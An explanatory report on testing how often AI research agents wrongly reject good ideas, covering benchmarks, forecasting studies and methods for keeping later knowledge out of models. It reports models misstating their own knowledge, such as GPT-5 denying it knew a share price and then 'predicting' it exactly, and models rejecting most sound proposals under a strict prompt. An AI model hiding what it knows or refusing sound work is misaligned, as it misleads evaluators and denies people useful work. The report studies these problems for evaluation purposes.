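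Each question must be final before anyone consults the future collection. Its record contains the text, the date, the generating system, the system's ranking and the earlier papers it was based on. Nobody may edit this record afterwards, and a correction creates a new version of the test. Without this rule, people could gradually adjust the questions to fit what they learn about later research.

A program then finds the eight future papers whose abstracts are most similar to each question. GPT-4.1 reads these abstracts and chooses one of four outcomes:

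| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Answered | Later papers largely settle the question |
| Partially addressed | Later papers make relevant progress but leave the main point open |
| Posed but open | Other researchers ask essentially the same question without settling it |
| Not addressed | The future collection contains no meaningful follow-up |

A separate label records whether later work supported, weakened or refuted the assumption behind the question, or left it plausible. Another value of this label marks questions with no such assumption to test. The HD 209458 b question is labeled "answered" and "refuted" because three later analyses found a normal amount of water. Mao counts a question with a refuted assumption as a success because it pointed to a mistake in the literature.

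After a small trial with ten questions per generator, Mao enlarged both collections and compared six ways of generating questions:

| Source of the questions | Number | At least partly taken up | Answered | Assumption refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier papers, fixed template | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Most cited earlier papers, fixed template | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Open questions in review articles | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
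| GPT-4.1 reading earlier abstracts | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicting findings, fixed template | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Conflicting findings, worded by GPT-4.1 | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

Later work almost always followed up on the questions that GPT-4.1 wrote on its own, but rarely answered them. Only 5% of these questions named a specific planet or other object, compared with at least 95% of the questions based on conflicting findings. A broad question about a popular topic will nearly always get some follow-up.

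Mao also repeated the comparison for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024 to test whether memory of later research explained the results. GPT-4.1's own questions got answers 14.7% of the time for the three dates within its training period and 16.0% for 2024, whose follow-up papers it couldn't have read. This is some evidence against a large effect of memory, although the 2024 figure is based on only 50 questions.

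The percentages also depend on which later papers the judge can see. When Mao judged the original ten questions again with the larger collection, four labels changed. A tester should therefore fix the rules for collecting later papers before the agent starts, and shouldn't compare percentages from different collections.

### How far two raters agreed

Mao checked the labels on 90 questions with two human raters. One was the first author of a question-generating system in the test, who didn't know which system had written each question. The other was a paid professional team. They gave the same label to 41% to 44% of the questions.

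Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of identical labels, and p_e is the share expected if both raters had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. If the raters agree on 43% of cases and would agree on 31% by chance, kappa is 0.12 / 0.69, or about 0.17. Mao found this value for both the outcome labels and the labels on assumptions.

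GPT-4.1 agreed with the professional team slightly better, at 0.26. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other at 0.60 but with the team at only 0.21. A tester who only compared one model with another would have greatly overestimated how reliable the labels were. Mao blames the definitions more than the judges, and proposes using fewer labels, with conditions that people can check.

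In another check, Mao gave GPT-4.1 the papers found for a different question. The share of questions it judged at least partly taken up fell from 74% to 20%, so its judgments depended on more than a shared general topic. It still counted a fifth of the questions as taken up based on mismatched papers.

The comparison between generators is more reliable than the individual percentages. GPT-4.1's questions about conflicting findings got more answers than the questions it wrote unaided, whichever of the three judging models was used. Other researchers should still repeat the work, because the same group designed the protocol and one of the competing systems.

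### Testing supplied ideas with the same protocol

To find wrongful rejections, a tester has to change several parts of Mao's protocol:

| | Mao's protocol | Test of wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the items | The system invents questions | The tester supplies ideas |
| Locked before anyone sees later work | The questions | The ideas and the agent's verdicts |
| Evidence of success | Later papers address the question | Another team reproduces the predicted gain |
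| Refuted assumption | Counts as a success | Usually means that the idea failed |
| Result | Share of questions taken up or answered | Miss rate and false-acceptance rate |

A refuted assumption counts in favor of a question that tested it but against a proposal that relied on it. For example, it was useful to ask whether HD 209458 b really had so little water. A proposal to explain how the planet lost its water would have failed, because the water wasn't missing.

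Measured results should also make outcomes easier to label. Two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a method beat its baseline in two separate studies than on whether a paper "partially addresses" a question. They can first label a small sample from another period, and the tester can rewrite the labeling rules if their agreement (kappa) is low.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

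Two large studies have tested whether models can predict experimental results, but in both, the model chooses between two ideas. Wen and colleagues took their pairs from conference papers and split them at 1 June 2024, the cutoff for GPT-4.1's training data. They trained on older pairs, and each test pair includes at least one idea from after the cutoff. Their search tool returned only papers from before the cutoff.

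In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan used public leaderboards and trained much smaller models. They removed names, years and results from the descriptions. No idea appears in both the training and test sets, but the two sets cover the same years.

| | Wen and colleagues | Mule and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
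| Pairs for training | 6,000 | 10,619 |
| Pairs for testing | 1,585 | 869 |
| Accuracy before training on pairs | GPT-4.1: about 52% | Qwen3-8B: 20% |
| Accuracy after training on pairs | GPT-4.1: 77.0% | Qwen3-8B: 77.1% |
| Another model without this training | o3: close to GPT-4.1's 52% | GPT-5: 61.1% |

Both studies showed every pair to the model twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guesses separately each time would score 25%, as Mule and colleagues point out. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 52% as no better than guessing, which is true only if the model almost always made the same choice in both orders. If it had done so on 70% of the pairs, for example, it would have been right on about 74% of those. The human experts saw each pair once, so their 48.9% was close to guessing.

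The study by Wen and colleagues is closer to a backtest because it splits its data by date. The 77.1% score reported by Mule and colleagues shows that a small model can learn patterns that distinguish successful methods of the same period, but not that it can predict later ones. They also tested models on 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later, and their best model scored 49.1% while GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so even these papers may have been in its training data.

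Both groups checked whether their models relied on shortcuts. Wen and colleagues found that their system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and that it slightly preferred longer descriptions. Mule and colleagues found that rewording the winning ideas changed the results little, and that their trained models made the same choice for more than 85% of the pairs when the order of the two ideas was swapped. But most of these models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One model was trained to explain its choices, and its explanations sometimes gave "more recent" as a reason for preferring an idea, although the descriptions included no dates.

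### Turning a ranking into a miss rate

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show whether a model would accept either of them. The model has to pick one even if it would reject both or test both. Accuracy on pairs therefore can't be converted directly into a miss rate.

A fixed acceptance quota turns comparisons between ideas into accept-or-reject decisions. The tester compares each idea with several others, ranks all the ideas by the share of comparisons they win, and accepts ideas from the top of the list until the quota is filled. Suppose the tester does this for the 120 ideas in the sample set, with a quota of 60. If 45 of the 60 known-good ideas are in the top half, the miss rate is 25%. The other 15 accepted ideas come from the 60 comparison ideas, so the false-acceptance rate is also 25%.

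As with planted ideas, a small quota causes misses even if the ranking is perfect. With a quota of 12, the agent would miss at least 48 of the 60 known-good ideas. Before seeing the ranking, the tester should set the quota to match the share of ideas that the agent can test in practice. Mule and colleagues suggest that their models could shortlist ideas in this way, but they haven't tested how well that would work.

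*HindSight* reports results that allow a rough calculation of this kind. A language model scored 100 ideas written by a system that could search earlier papers, and 43 of them received an overall score above the median. Forty of the 100 later matched papers with above-median impact. Accepting the 43 high-scoring ideas would have included 17 of those 40 and 26 of the other 60. This gives a miss rate of 57.5% and a false-acceptance rate of 43.3%, no better than drawing 43 ideas at random. The labels depend on whether a similar paper later became prominent, so they don't show that the 23 missed ideas would have worked.

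### Forecasting whether an advance will happen

The yes-or-no questions in CUSP are closer to a decision about a single idea. Wu and colleagues turned each real advance into a claim that it would happen by a certain date, then had a language model alter many of the claims to make them false. Six models answered questions about events after their training data ended. None got more than 52.6% right, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1%, although it picked the right technical approach from four options in 79.2% of cases.

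GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer yes, while most of the other models tended to answer no. Models with opposite tendencies can have the same accuracy but very different miss rates, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't show how many good ideas a model would reject.

The scores may reflect more than foresight. GPT-5.4 scored barely higher, about 50%, on events from within its training period, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't fully explain its result. The claims labeled false may also not all be false, because nobody ran an experiment to refute them. A paper that Wu and colleagues didn't use could show that an altered claim is true.

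Given the same evidence, people answered 73.0% of questions about 100 advances in AI correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, so the questions weren't impossible. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened. They were supposed to skip any they recognized, but some may have remembered more than they realized.

Predicting whether an idea will succeed is also different from deciding whether to try it. One question was whether researchers would find a certain type of compound that strengthens opioid pain relief in mice without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because such a specific finding was unlikely by the stated date. The finding did appear, but a low estimate may still have been reasonable. Suppose an idea has a 15% chance of saving 400 hours of computing and a pilot takes 20 hours. The expected saving is 60 hours,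 so the pilot is worth running even though the idea will probably fail. A backtest should therefore have the agent decide whether to run a pilot that takes a stated amount of computing time, as well as predict whether the idea will succeed.

All six models also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. As a result, a model may reject an idea that it expects to work eventually if the question sets a short deadline.

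### Sealed verdicts on current ideas

A forward test avoids reconstructing the past. The agent judges ideas whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so no model can have read the answers in advance. The organiser seals the verdicts, and the assessors score them when the results arrive.

Mao has started a test of this kind for generated questions. Four automatic generators each produced 50 questions from a collection of 9,133 papers, and Mao published the 200 questions with their hashes on 17 August 2026. The scoring will use papers from 2027 to 2030, which nobody may collect before 2031. The gap of four and a half months before the scoring period excludes some papers that were already close to publication in August. Mao fixed the scoring method in advance, but will also report results under a more reliable set of outcome labels if one exists by then.

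A forward test of rejections would seal verdicts on supplied ideas in the same way. Somebody must also try the ideas the agent rejected. If a laboratory sees the verdicts and tests only the accepted ideas, it will again have no results for the others. Sealing prevents the verdicts from influencing this choice, but researchers still choose what to work on by their own judgement. A laboratory can also test a random sample of the ideas none of its members chose, which would show how the agent does on ideas that people also overlook.

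By 2031, few people will still be using an agent from 2026. A laboratory that runs many short experiments can get an answer sooner by sealing the agent's verdicts on all the pilots it has planned for the next three months. Some forecasts resolve even faster. Wu and colleagues asked models to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of agents that operate a computer, would reach 83%. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

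## Keeping later knowledge out of the model

Sealed verdicts on current ideas take months or years to score, so most testers will use ideas whose outcomes are already public. The agent can then learn how an idea turned out in two ways, which have to be blocked separately. It can read about the outcome during the test, usually through a search tool, or its language model may have learned the outcome in training and stored it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

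### Search tools and trained weights

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain how later information gets past the date filters of ordinary search engines. A page can keep its original date after an update, and an old article can carry new headlines in its sidebar. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. The order of the results can also reflect later events, as with OWE-Bench's search service. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 ranked pages about American politics highly, although the date had no strong link with politics until 2021.

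Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured leakage through search separately. They gave three models 827 questions about events that happened after all the models' training data ended, so the weights couldn't contain the answers. The models had to forecast each event as of a date before it happened. Without search, less than 1% of the reasoning behind the forecasts, weighted by its influence, used information from after that date. With date-filtered search, the share was between 16.7% and 18.5%.

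A closed collection of dated papers, like Mao's, prevents most leaks of this kind. The tester should also check the agent's standing instructions for later information. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for Claude's web application named the US president inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

None of this changes what a model learned in training. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a research-agent study, limits searches to papers from before 1 January 2026 but acknowledges that it can't fully control what the models already know. The researchers asked five models about ten later papers and found no reliable recall. Ten papers are too few to rule out a problem, because a model that knew 26% of the later papers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of knowing none of the ten.

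### Why contamination usually flatters the agent

An agent that knows an idea succeeded will usually accept it, so the measured miss rate is too low, as in the earlier example of famous ideas. If the agent also recognizes a few of the failures and rejects them, its false-acceptance rate falls too, just as both rates would fall if the agent had better judgement.

The main exception is the novelty check, where a model that recognizes a published method rejects it, which raises the miss rate. Guo's results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that recognition doesn't always change the verdict.

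Contamination probably distorts results most in the hard group. An agent is likely to accept a promising-looking idea whether or not it knows the outcome, so knowing the outcome matters more for an idea that most raters would have turned down. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a statistical model of forecasting, in which leakage is concentrated on outcomes that surprised most forecasters and that the training data covered well. A surprisingly low miss rate on hard, well-known ideas is therefore a reason to suspect contamination.

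A contaminated test can still be useful, because contamination usually makes an agent's judgement look better than it is. Ho and colleagues found that models approved most weak proposals, and some of the models may have seen the reviewers' public verdicts in training. Knowing those verdicts would have helped the models reject weak proposals, so contamination can't easily explain their leniency. Similarly, an agent with a high miss rate on ideas it may already know probably does reject good ideas, provided the tester has set aside rejections for lack of novelty. A low miss rate on the same ideas would be much weaker evidence of good judgement.

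### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable. Paleka and colleagues warn that this date doesn't guarantee the model knows nothing later. The date may cover only the main stage of training, and examples the developer added afterwards may contain newer facts. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November, it correctly answered 15 November, a date that officials had announced only on 8 November. The example isn't conclusive, because newspapers in October had already discussed a possible November visit and the model could have guessed.

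A model's release date is a safer limit if the developer doesn't change the model or its instructions later. But it may exclude many ideas that the model doesn't know. Measuring where the model's knowledge ends can recover some of them.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates where each model's knowledge ends, using 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question is about a fact that first became public in that month and would be hard for a model to infer from earlier information. The models answered without search. The paper then fits each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines and settles at a low level, and it takes the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge.

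*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 American financial facts and a different rule. The rule sets the boundary at the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stays above the midpoint between its earlier accuracy and chance.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
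| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, earlier for some subjects | March 2026 | FinCutBench |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | FinCutBench |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | Qian and colleagues |

A tester who relied on the stated cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol would treat about four months of possibly known ideas as new. The Llama figure shows the opposite error, treating new ideas as known, but it may not apply to research ideas, because a model that can't pick the right share price may still know which research methods succeeded.

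Some measured boundaries are also imprecise. For Claude Haiku 4.5, repeating the analysis on resampled questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025. Its developer gives two dates, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of all training data. Boundaries also differ between subjects. For Claude Haiku 5.5, FinCutBench found March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy. A tester therefore needs questions about machine-learning research to find the boundary that matters for research ideas.

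A model can also know an outcome without using it in a judgement. In FinCutBench, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recalled 87% of companies' quarterly earnings released before the point where its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of those released after. It then forecast the same earnings from older documents. Its forecasts were worse for the later results, but an older control model's forecasts worsened by about as much. Testers can use that point to identify where contamination is possible, but they still have to find out whether it changes the agent's verdicts.

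### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew on a past date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus forecasting tournaments. The models might know the outcomes of 201 questions, which were resolved before every model's cutoff, but not those of the other 276, which were resolved after every cutoff. The instruction was to assume that it was 1 January 2023, before any of the questions had an answer.

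Li and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in the models' performance between the two groups of questions, which would have nearly disappeared if the instruction had worked. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which is another reason for testers to prefer obscure ideas.

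Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. When they wrote out their reasoning under the date instruction, the three models trained specifically for reasoning had larger remaining gaps than the other six (0.097 against 0.067). Yet an automatic audit found no reference to later events in 98.8% of their written reasoning, compared with 98.2% for the others. People who checked a sample of 36 texts agreed with the audit 94% of the time. A tester therefore can't conclude that an agent's verdict is free of later knowledge just because its stated reasons contain nothing from after the assumed date.

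Some leaks were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 at 100% and cited parliamentary votes that it should not have used. A less clear example is Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast of a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, which cited how rarely wars end within a year. Li and colleagues treat the accurate forecast as a likely sign of later knowledge, but a careful forecaster without that knowledge could have given the same answer.

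Early forecasts by people on Metaculus suggest that harder questions don't explain why the models did worse on the later group. These people scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. But they forecast soon after each question opened, whereas the models had to forecast both groups as if it were January 2023. A model that followed this instruction would predict events in 2025 less accurately than those in 2023, which could account for part of the gap.

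Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this difficulty. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Those scores are equivalent to always giving the true outcome a probability of about 63% and 55%. GPT-5.1's stated cutoff is September 2024, so if that date is right, it couldn't know the outcomes. Li and colleagues place DeepSeek's cutoff around the end of 2024, after most or all of the outcomes. On questions whose outcomes neither model could know, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23, so greater general ability is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions.

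The comparison depends on the cutoff dates. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, and Qian and colleagues report that the developer has never published one. DeepSeek's training data may also have included more of the background to the events without including their outcomes. But for a backtest set in January 2023, that background is later knowledge too.

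Qian and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as of a past date can hide its knowledge without removing it. The models they tested chose a value, such as a share price, and said in the same answer whether they already knew it or were predicting it. When GPT-5 was told to answer as of a date just before the value became public, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1% of answers, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Guessing would give about 27%. In one case, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then "predicted" the exact figure, $55.51.

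Removing the items that a model says it knows isn't enough either. When GPT-5 said it didn't know a fact from within its measured period of knowledge, it still picked the correct value from four options about 75% of the time. For facts from after that period, it did so about 33% of the time. Picking from four options is easier than naming a paper from memory, so recognition probes may give different results, but a model's ordinary denial of knowledge is weak evidence that it doesn't know.

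### Four remedies and their costs

Stronger remedies choose different ideas, check the agent's reasons, or change the model.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that postdate training | Knowledge of outcomes in the weights | Early drafts and errors in the cutoff date | Few ideas, with little time for their outcomes to become clear |
| Filtering leaked claims | Later facts that the agent gives as reasons | Knowledge that affects the verdict without appearing in the reasons | Extra searches and model calls for every idea |
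| Training a model to respect dates | Many of the same stated facts | The same unstated knowledge | Access to the weights, dated examples and a modified model |
| Models trained only on old text | Almost all later knowledge | Documents with wrong dates or later additions | A much weaker model |

Using newer ideas is the only one of these remedies that changes neither the agent nor how it normally works. Ho and colleagues set a reasonable standard. For one analysis, they use only submissions to ICLR 2026 and models with sufficiently documented cutoffs before September 2025. They claim only that this reduces the risk of contamination, because a submission may have circulated earlier.

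Filtering leaves later knowledge in the model but is meant to keep it out of the argument. In TimeSPEC, a system built by Zhang, Chen and Stadie, the model first drafts a forecast using date-filtered search. The system then splits the stated reasons into single claims and looks for the earliest date on which anyone could have known each one. If a claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which is checked the same way. The final forecast may use only the original question and the claims that passed.

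To measure what remains, the researchers weight each claim by its Shapley value φ, the average change in the forecast's score from adding the claim, over every order in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is:

leakage = Σ_i |φ_i| ℓ_i / Σ_i |φ_i|

Here ℓ is 1 for a claim that is too recent and 0 otherwise. If three claims have values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is too recent, the leakage rate is 60%, although only a third of the claims leaked.

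On 1,942 questions that the three models could have seen in training, date-filtered search alone gave leakage rates of 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. TimeSPEC reduced them to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points. TimeSPEC therefore works well against later information from search, but seems less effective against later information learned in training, because that may still influence how the model that writes the final forecast interprets the approved claims. With a date instruction and no search, leakage was already as low as 1.0% to 5.2%, yet Li and colleagues found that about half of the models' advantage remained after such an instruction. The models and questions differ, but the leakage measure probably misses much of the problem because it counts only stated claims.

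Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, instead train a model to avoid evidence that is too recent. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers with dated evidence, and another language model checks the dates. If any answer in the group cites evidence that is too recent, each answer's reward is exp(−0.5n), where n is the number of claims in that answer that use such evidence. The reward is 1 for no such claims, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. If no answer in the group cites such evidence, the training rewards accurate predictions. This order prevents the model from being rewarded for accuracy it gained from evidence that is too recent.

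Zhang and Stadie used TEMPO to train two Qwen models to rank stocks, predict athletes' salaries and predict court decisions. When models were instructed to keep to the allowed date, about 2–13% of their claims still came from after it. Training reduced this to 0.6–3.7%. TimeSPEC leaked less in five of the six comparisons, but a TEMPO model needs only one pass for each question.

The stock results show why a low count of leaked claims may not be enough. The models ranked five companies by their returns over six months, during a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. After TEMPO training, the two models scored 0.625 and 0.630. On recent rankings whose outcomes they couldn't have seen, the models without TEMPO training scored 0.476 and 0.497, no better than chance. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to real predictive ability.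 But the trained models may still have remembered which companies did well in the pandemic, or the older returns may have been easier to predict.

TEMPO also needs open weights and examples from each kind of task, so an outside tester couldn't apply it to GPT-6 Astra. Even where training is possible, it may change how the model judges ideas. The tester would then be measuring the modified model's miss rate, and would have to show that it also holds for the original.

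### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date has no later knowledge to suppress. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, which was the largest such model when it appeared, according to its developers. It has 13 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States.

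Such a model would allow a very long backtest. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether a model trained on old text can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography. To look for wrongful rejections, a tester could instead give talkie descriptions of xerography and of failed copying methods from the same years. Nobody seriously disputes that xerography succeeded, and the model's training text should not mention photocopiers.

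Even this model's training data includes some later text, because a modern edition of an old book may contain a new introduction and a library may record the wrong date. The developers used a classifier to remove documents with out-of-period phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The larger version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The chat version has a further source of contamination, because its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to produce practice conversations. A tester would do better to start with the base version, which hasn't had this training.

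The developers also trained a modern twin on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the difference, and the two models do about equally well on basic language and number tasks. Poor transcription probably explains part of the remaining difference. In a controlled experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

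If talkie rejected 70% of the good inventions in such a test, that result wouldn't help us tell whether a frontier agent would reject 20% of comparable ideas or 60%. Talkie might reject xerography because it can't follow a technical argument that a stronger model could. When Levine and colleagues tested whether their old-text models could learn programming from examples, the only correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to the examples. A weak model could also accept a good invention without understanding it, so its correct verdicts are no easier to interpret than its mistakes.

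The twin is useful for the narrower question of how much modern text, including knowledge of the outcomes, lowers the miss rate of a model this size. If the twin rejected 50% of the inventions and talkie rejected 70%, the difference would suggest a reduction of about 20 percentage points. Larger models memorize more, so the effect could be greater in a frontier agent.

Smaller models with strict training dates are even less informative. Qian and colleagues tested models from three such families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy was between 25% and 30% on financial facts from both before and after their training cutoffs, close to the 27% expected from guessing. They showed almost no knowledge even of the years their training covered. Using an older model to get a longer backtest causes a milder form of the same problem.

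### A before-and-after audit

A tester can check whether the agent itself relies on remembered outcomes by comparing its verdicts on ideas from just before and just after the model's measured knowledge cutoff. If it does, it should reject a larger share of the good ideas from after the cutoff.

The simple version of this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie found that four leading models appeared contaminated even when every question concerned events after their training data ended. A model has more background knowledge about the period close to its cutoff, so it forecasts events soon after that date better than later ones, and this gradual decline looks like the effect of leaked answers. They prove that scores from an ordinary backtest can't separate leakage, recent background knowledge and skill. The check needs either a known boundary, where leakage should produce a sudden change, or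 a matched set of questions whose answers can't have leaked.

The following design uses both:

1. The tester writes about 50 multiple-choice questions for each of the last 24 months, on machine-learning results that first appeared in that month. The model answers without search. The tester finds the month in which its accuracy starts to fall and the month in which it settles at a lower level.
2. The tester leaves out ideas from the months in between. The test uses known-good and comparison ideas from the six months before the decline and the six months after it ends, dated by their earliest public version.
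3. The same raters judge both groups without knowing the outcomes. The tester matches the groups by topic and by the number of easy, medium and hard ideas.
4. For every idea, the agent gets a frozen collection of papers that ends the same length of time before the idea appeared. This gives it recent background for both groups.
5. The tester runs an older model, whose training ended before both periods, on the same ideas with the same instructions and papers.

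The older model shows whether the later ideas are harder for reasons that the raters missed. In an invented example, the results could be:

| Known-good ideas rejected | Before the boundary | After the boundary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent under test | 15 of 60 (25%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | +20 points |
| Older model | 30 of 60 (50%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | +5 points |

The agent's miss rate rose by 15 points more than the older model's. This difference estimates how much remembered outcomes lowered the earlier figure, but it is very uncertain because there were so few ideas. Treating all four results as independent gives a 95% range from about −9 to 39 points. With the same percentages, the tester would need about 160 known-good ideas in each period for the range to exclude zero.

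The false-acceptance rate helps to interpret the change. If the agent rejects more of the later good ideas and accepts fewer of the later bad ones, it may be more cautious about unfamiliar topics. If both error rates rise, a more likely explanation is that it can't rely on remembering how the later ideas turned out.

Both groups must also go through the same procedure. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) does this in a similar check on a language model that picks out the main results of mathematics papers. The paper applies the same extraction and sampling rules to its main sample and to 1,418 papers posted after the model's release. It leaves out one of its measures, novelty, for both groups because that measure requires earlier papers from the same period.

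Before relying on an audit that finds no contamination, the tester can check whether it would detect contamination if there were any. Zhang and Stadie trained pairs of models that were identical except that one in each pair was given leaked answers. Their method found the leaks and reported none on clean questions. A tester could similarly train an open model on the outcomes of half the earlier ideas and check whether the audit detects the leak.

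A small difference between results for ideas published just before and just after training ended doesn't show that the model lacks later knowledge about much older ideas. A paper that appeared a month before training ended may occur once in the training data, while a successful method from three years earlier may occur thousands of times. To test older ideas, the tester can compare them with a clean group of unpublished laboratory results from the same period, matched by topic and difficulty. If the agent misses 20% of the published ideas and 45% of the unpublished ones, and the older model shows no such difference, 45% is the safer estimate of the agent's miss rate.

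## Calculating the miss rate and comparing it with the right baseline

After dealing with contamination, a tester still has to compare the miss rate with a baseline. The simplest baseline is an agent that accepts ideas at random. If it accepts 80% of all ideas, it misses about 20% of the good ones, but it also accepts about 80% of the comparison ideas. The tester can therefore measure how much better the tested agent does than random choice by subtracting the share of comparison ideas it accepts from the share of known-good ideas it accepts. With a miss rate of 20%, an agent that accepts 75% of the comparison ideas beats random choice by 5 percentage points, and one that accepts 25% of them beats it by 55.

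### SoundnessBench under two prompts

The SoundnessBench results show how much a miss rate can change while this lead stays about the same. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed about the soundness of the method. They labeled a proposal strong if its average soundness score was at least 3 (641 proposals) and weak if it was at most 2 (458). They dropped everything in between, so the benchmark has none of the borderline cases that are common in a real pool of ideas.

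Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted a proposal from each paper, consisting of the hypothesis and experiment plan, with instructions to leave out the results. GPT-5.4 then split each proposal into single claims, and another model checked the claims against passages from the paper. A proposal stayed in the benchmark if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims.

| Average of 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
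|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 8.2% | 63.8% |
| False-acceptance rate | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Miss rate of a random agent with the same false-acceptance rate | 26.0% | 80.1% |
| Lead over random choice | 17.8 points | 16.3 points |

The strict prompt made the miss rate almost eight times as high, but the models' lead over random choice barely changed. The models mostly became more likely to reject anything. The strict prompt also told them to prefer rejection when information was incomplete. The extracts leave out much of each paper, so some of the extra misses may be reasonable.

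Errors in the labels explain little of the increase. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the strong proposals whose papers the conference had also chosen for a talk or a special mention. With the strict prompt, the models missed 61.3% of these, compared with 63.8% of all strong proposals.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain the results either. With the standard prompt, models whose training data predates the 2026 submissions falsely accepted 77.5% of that year's weak proposals, compared with 73.9% over all years. Removing method names and other identifying phrases changed the average rates by about one percentage point. Both checks use averages, so they could miss a few proposals that a particular model remembered.

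The models' decisions do depend on the content of the proposals. The researchers took 100 strong proposals and replaced the datasets and measures of success with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions. The flaws in the naturally weak proposals are harder to detect, and a model may approve a proposal even after identifying one. For example, one weak proposal claimed that a speech-processing method would save computation, but its plan didn't include measuring how much computation the method used. GPT-5.4 identified this omission but still approved the proposal.

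### Simple rules and human experts as baselines

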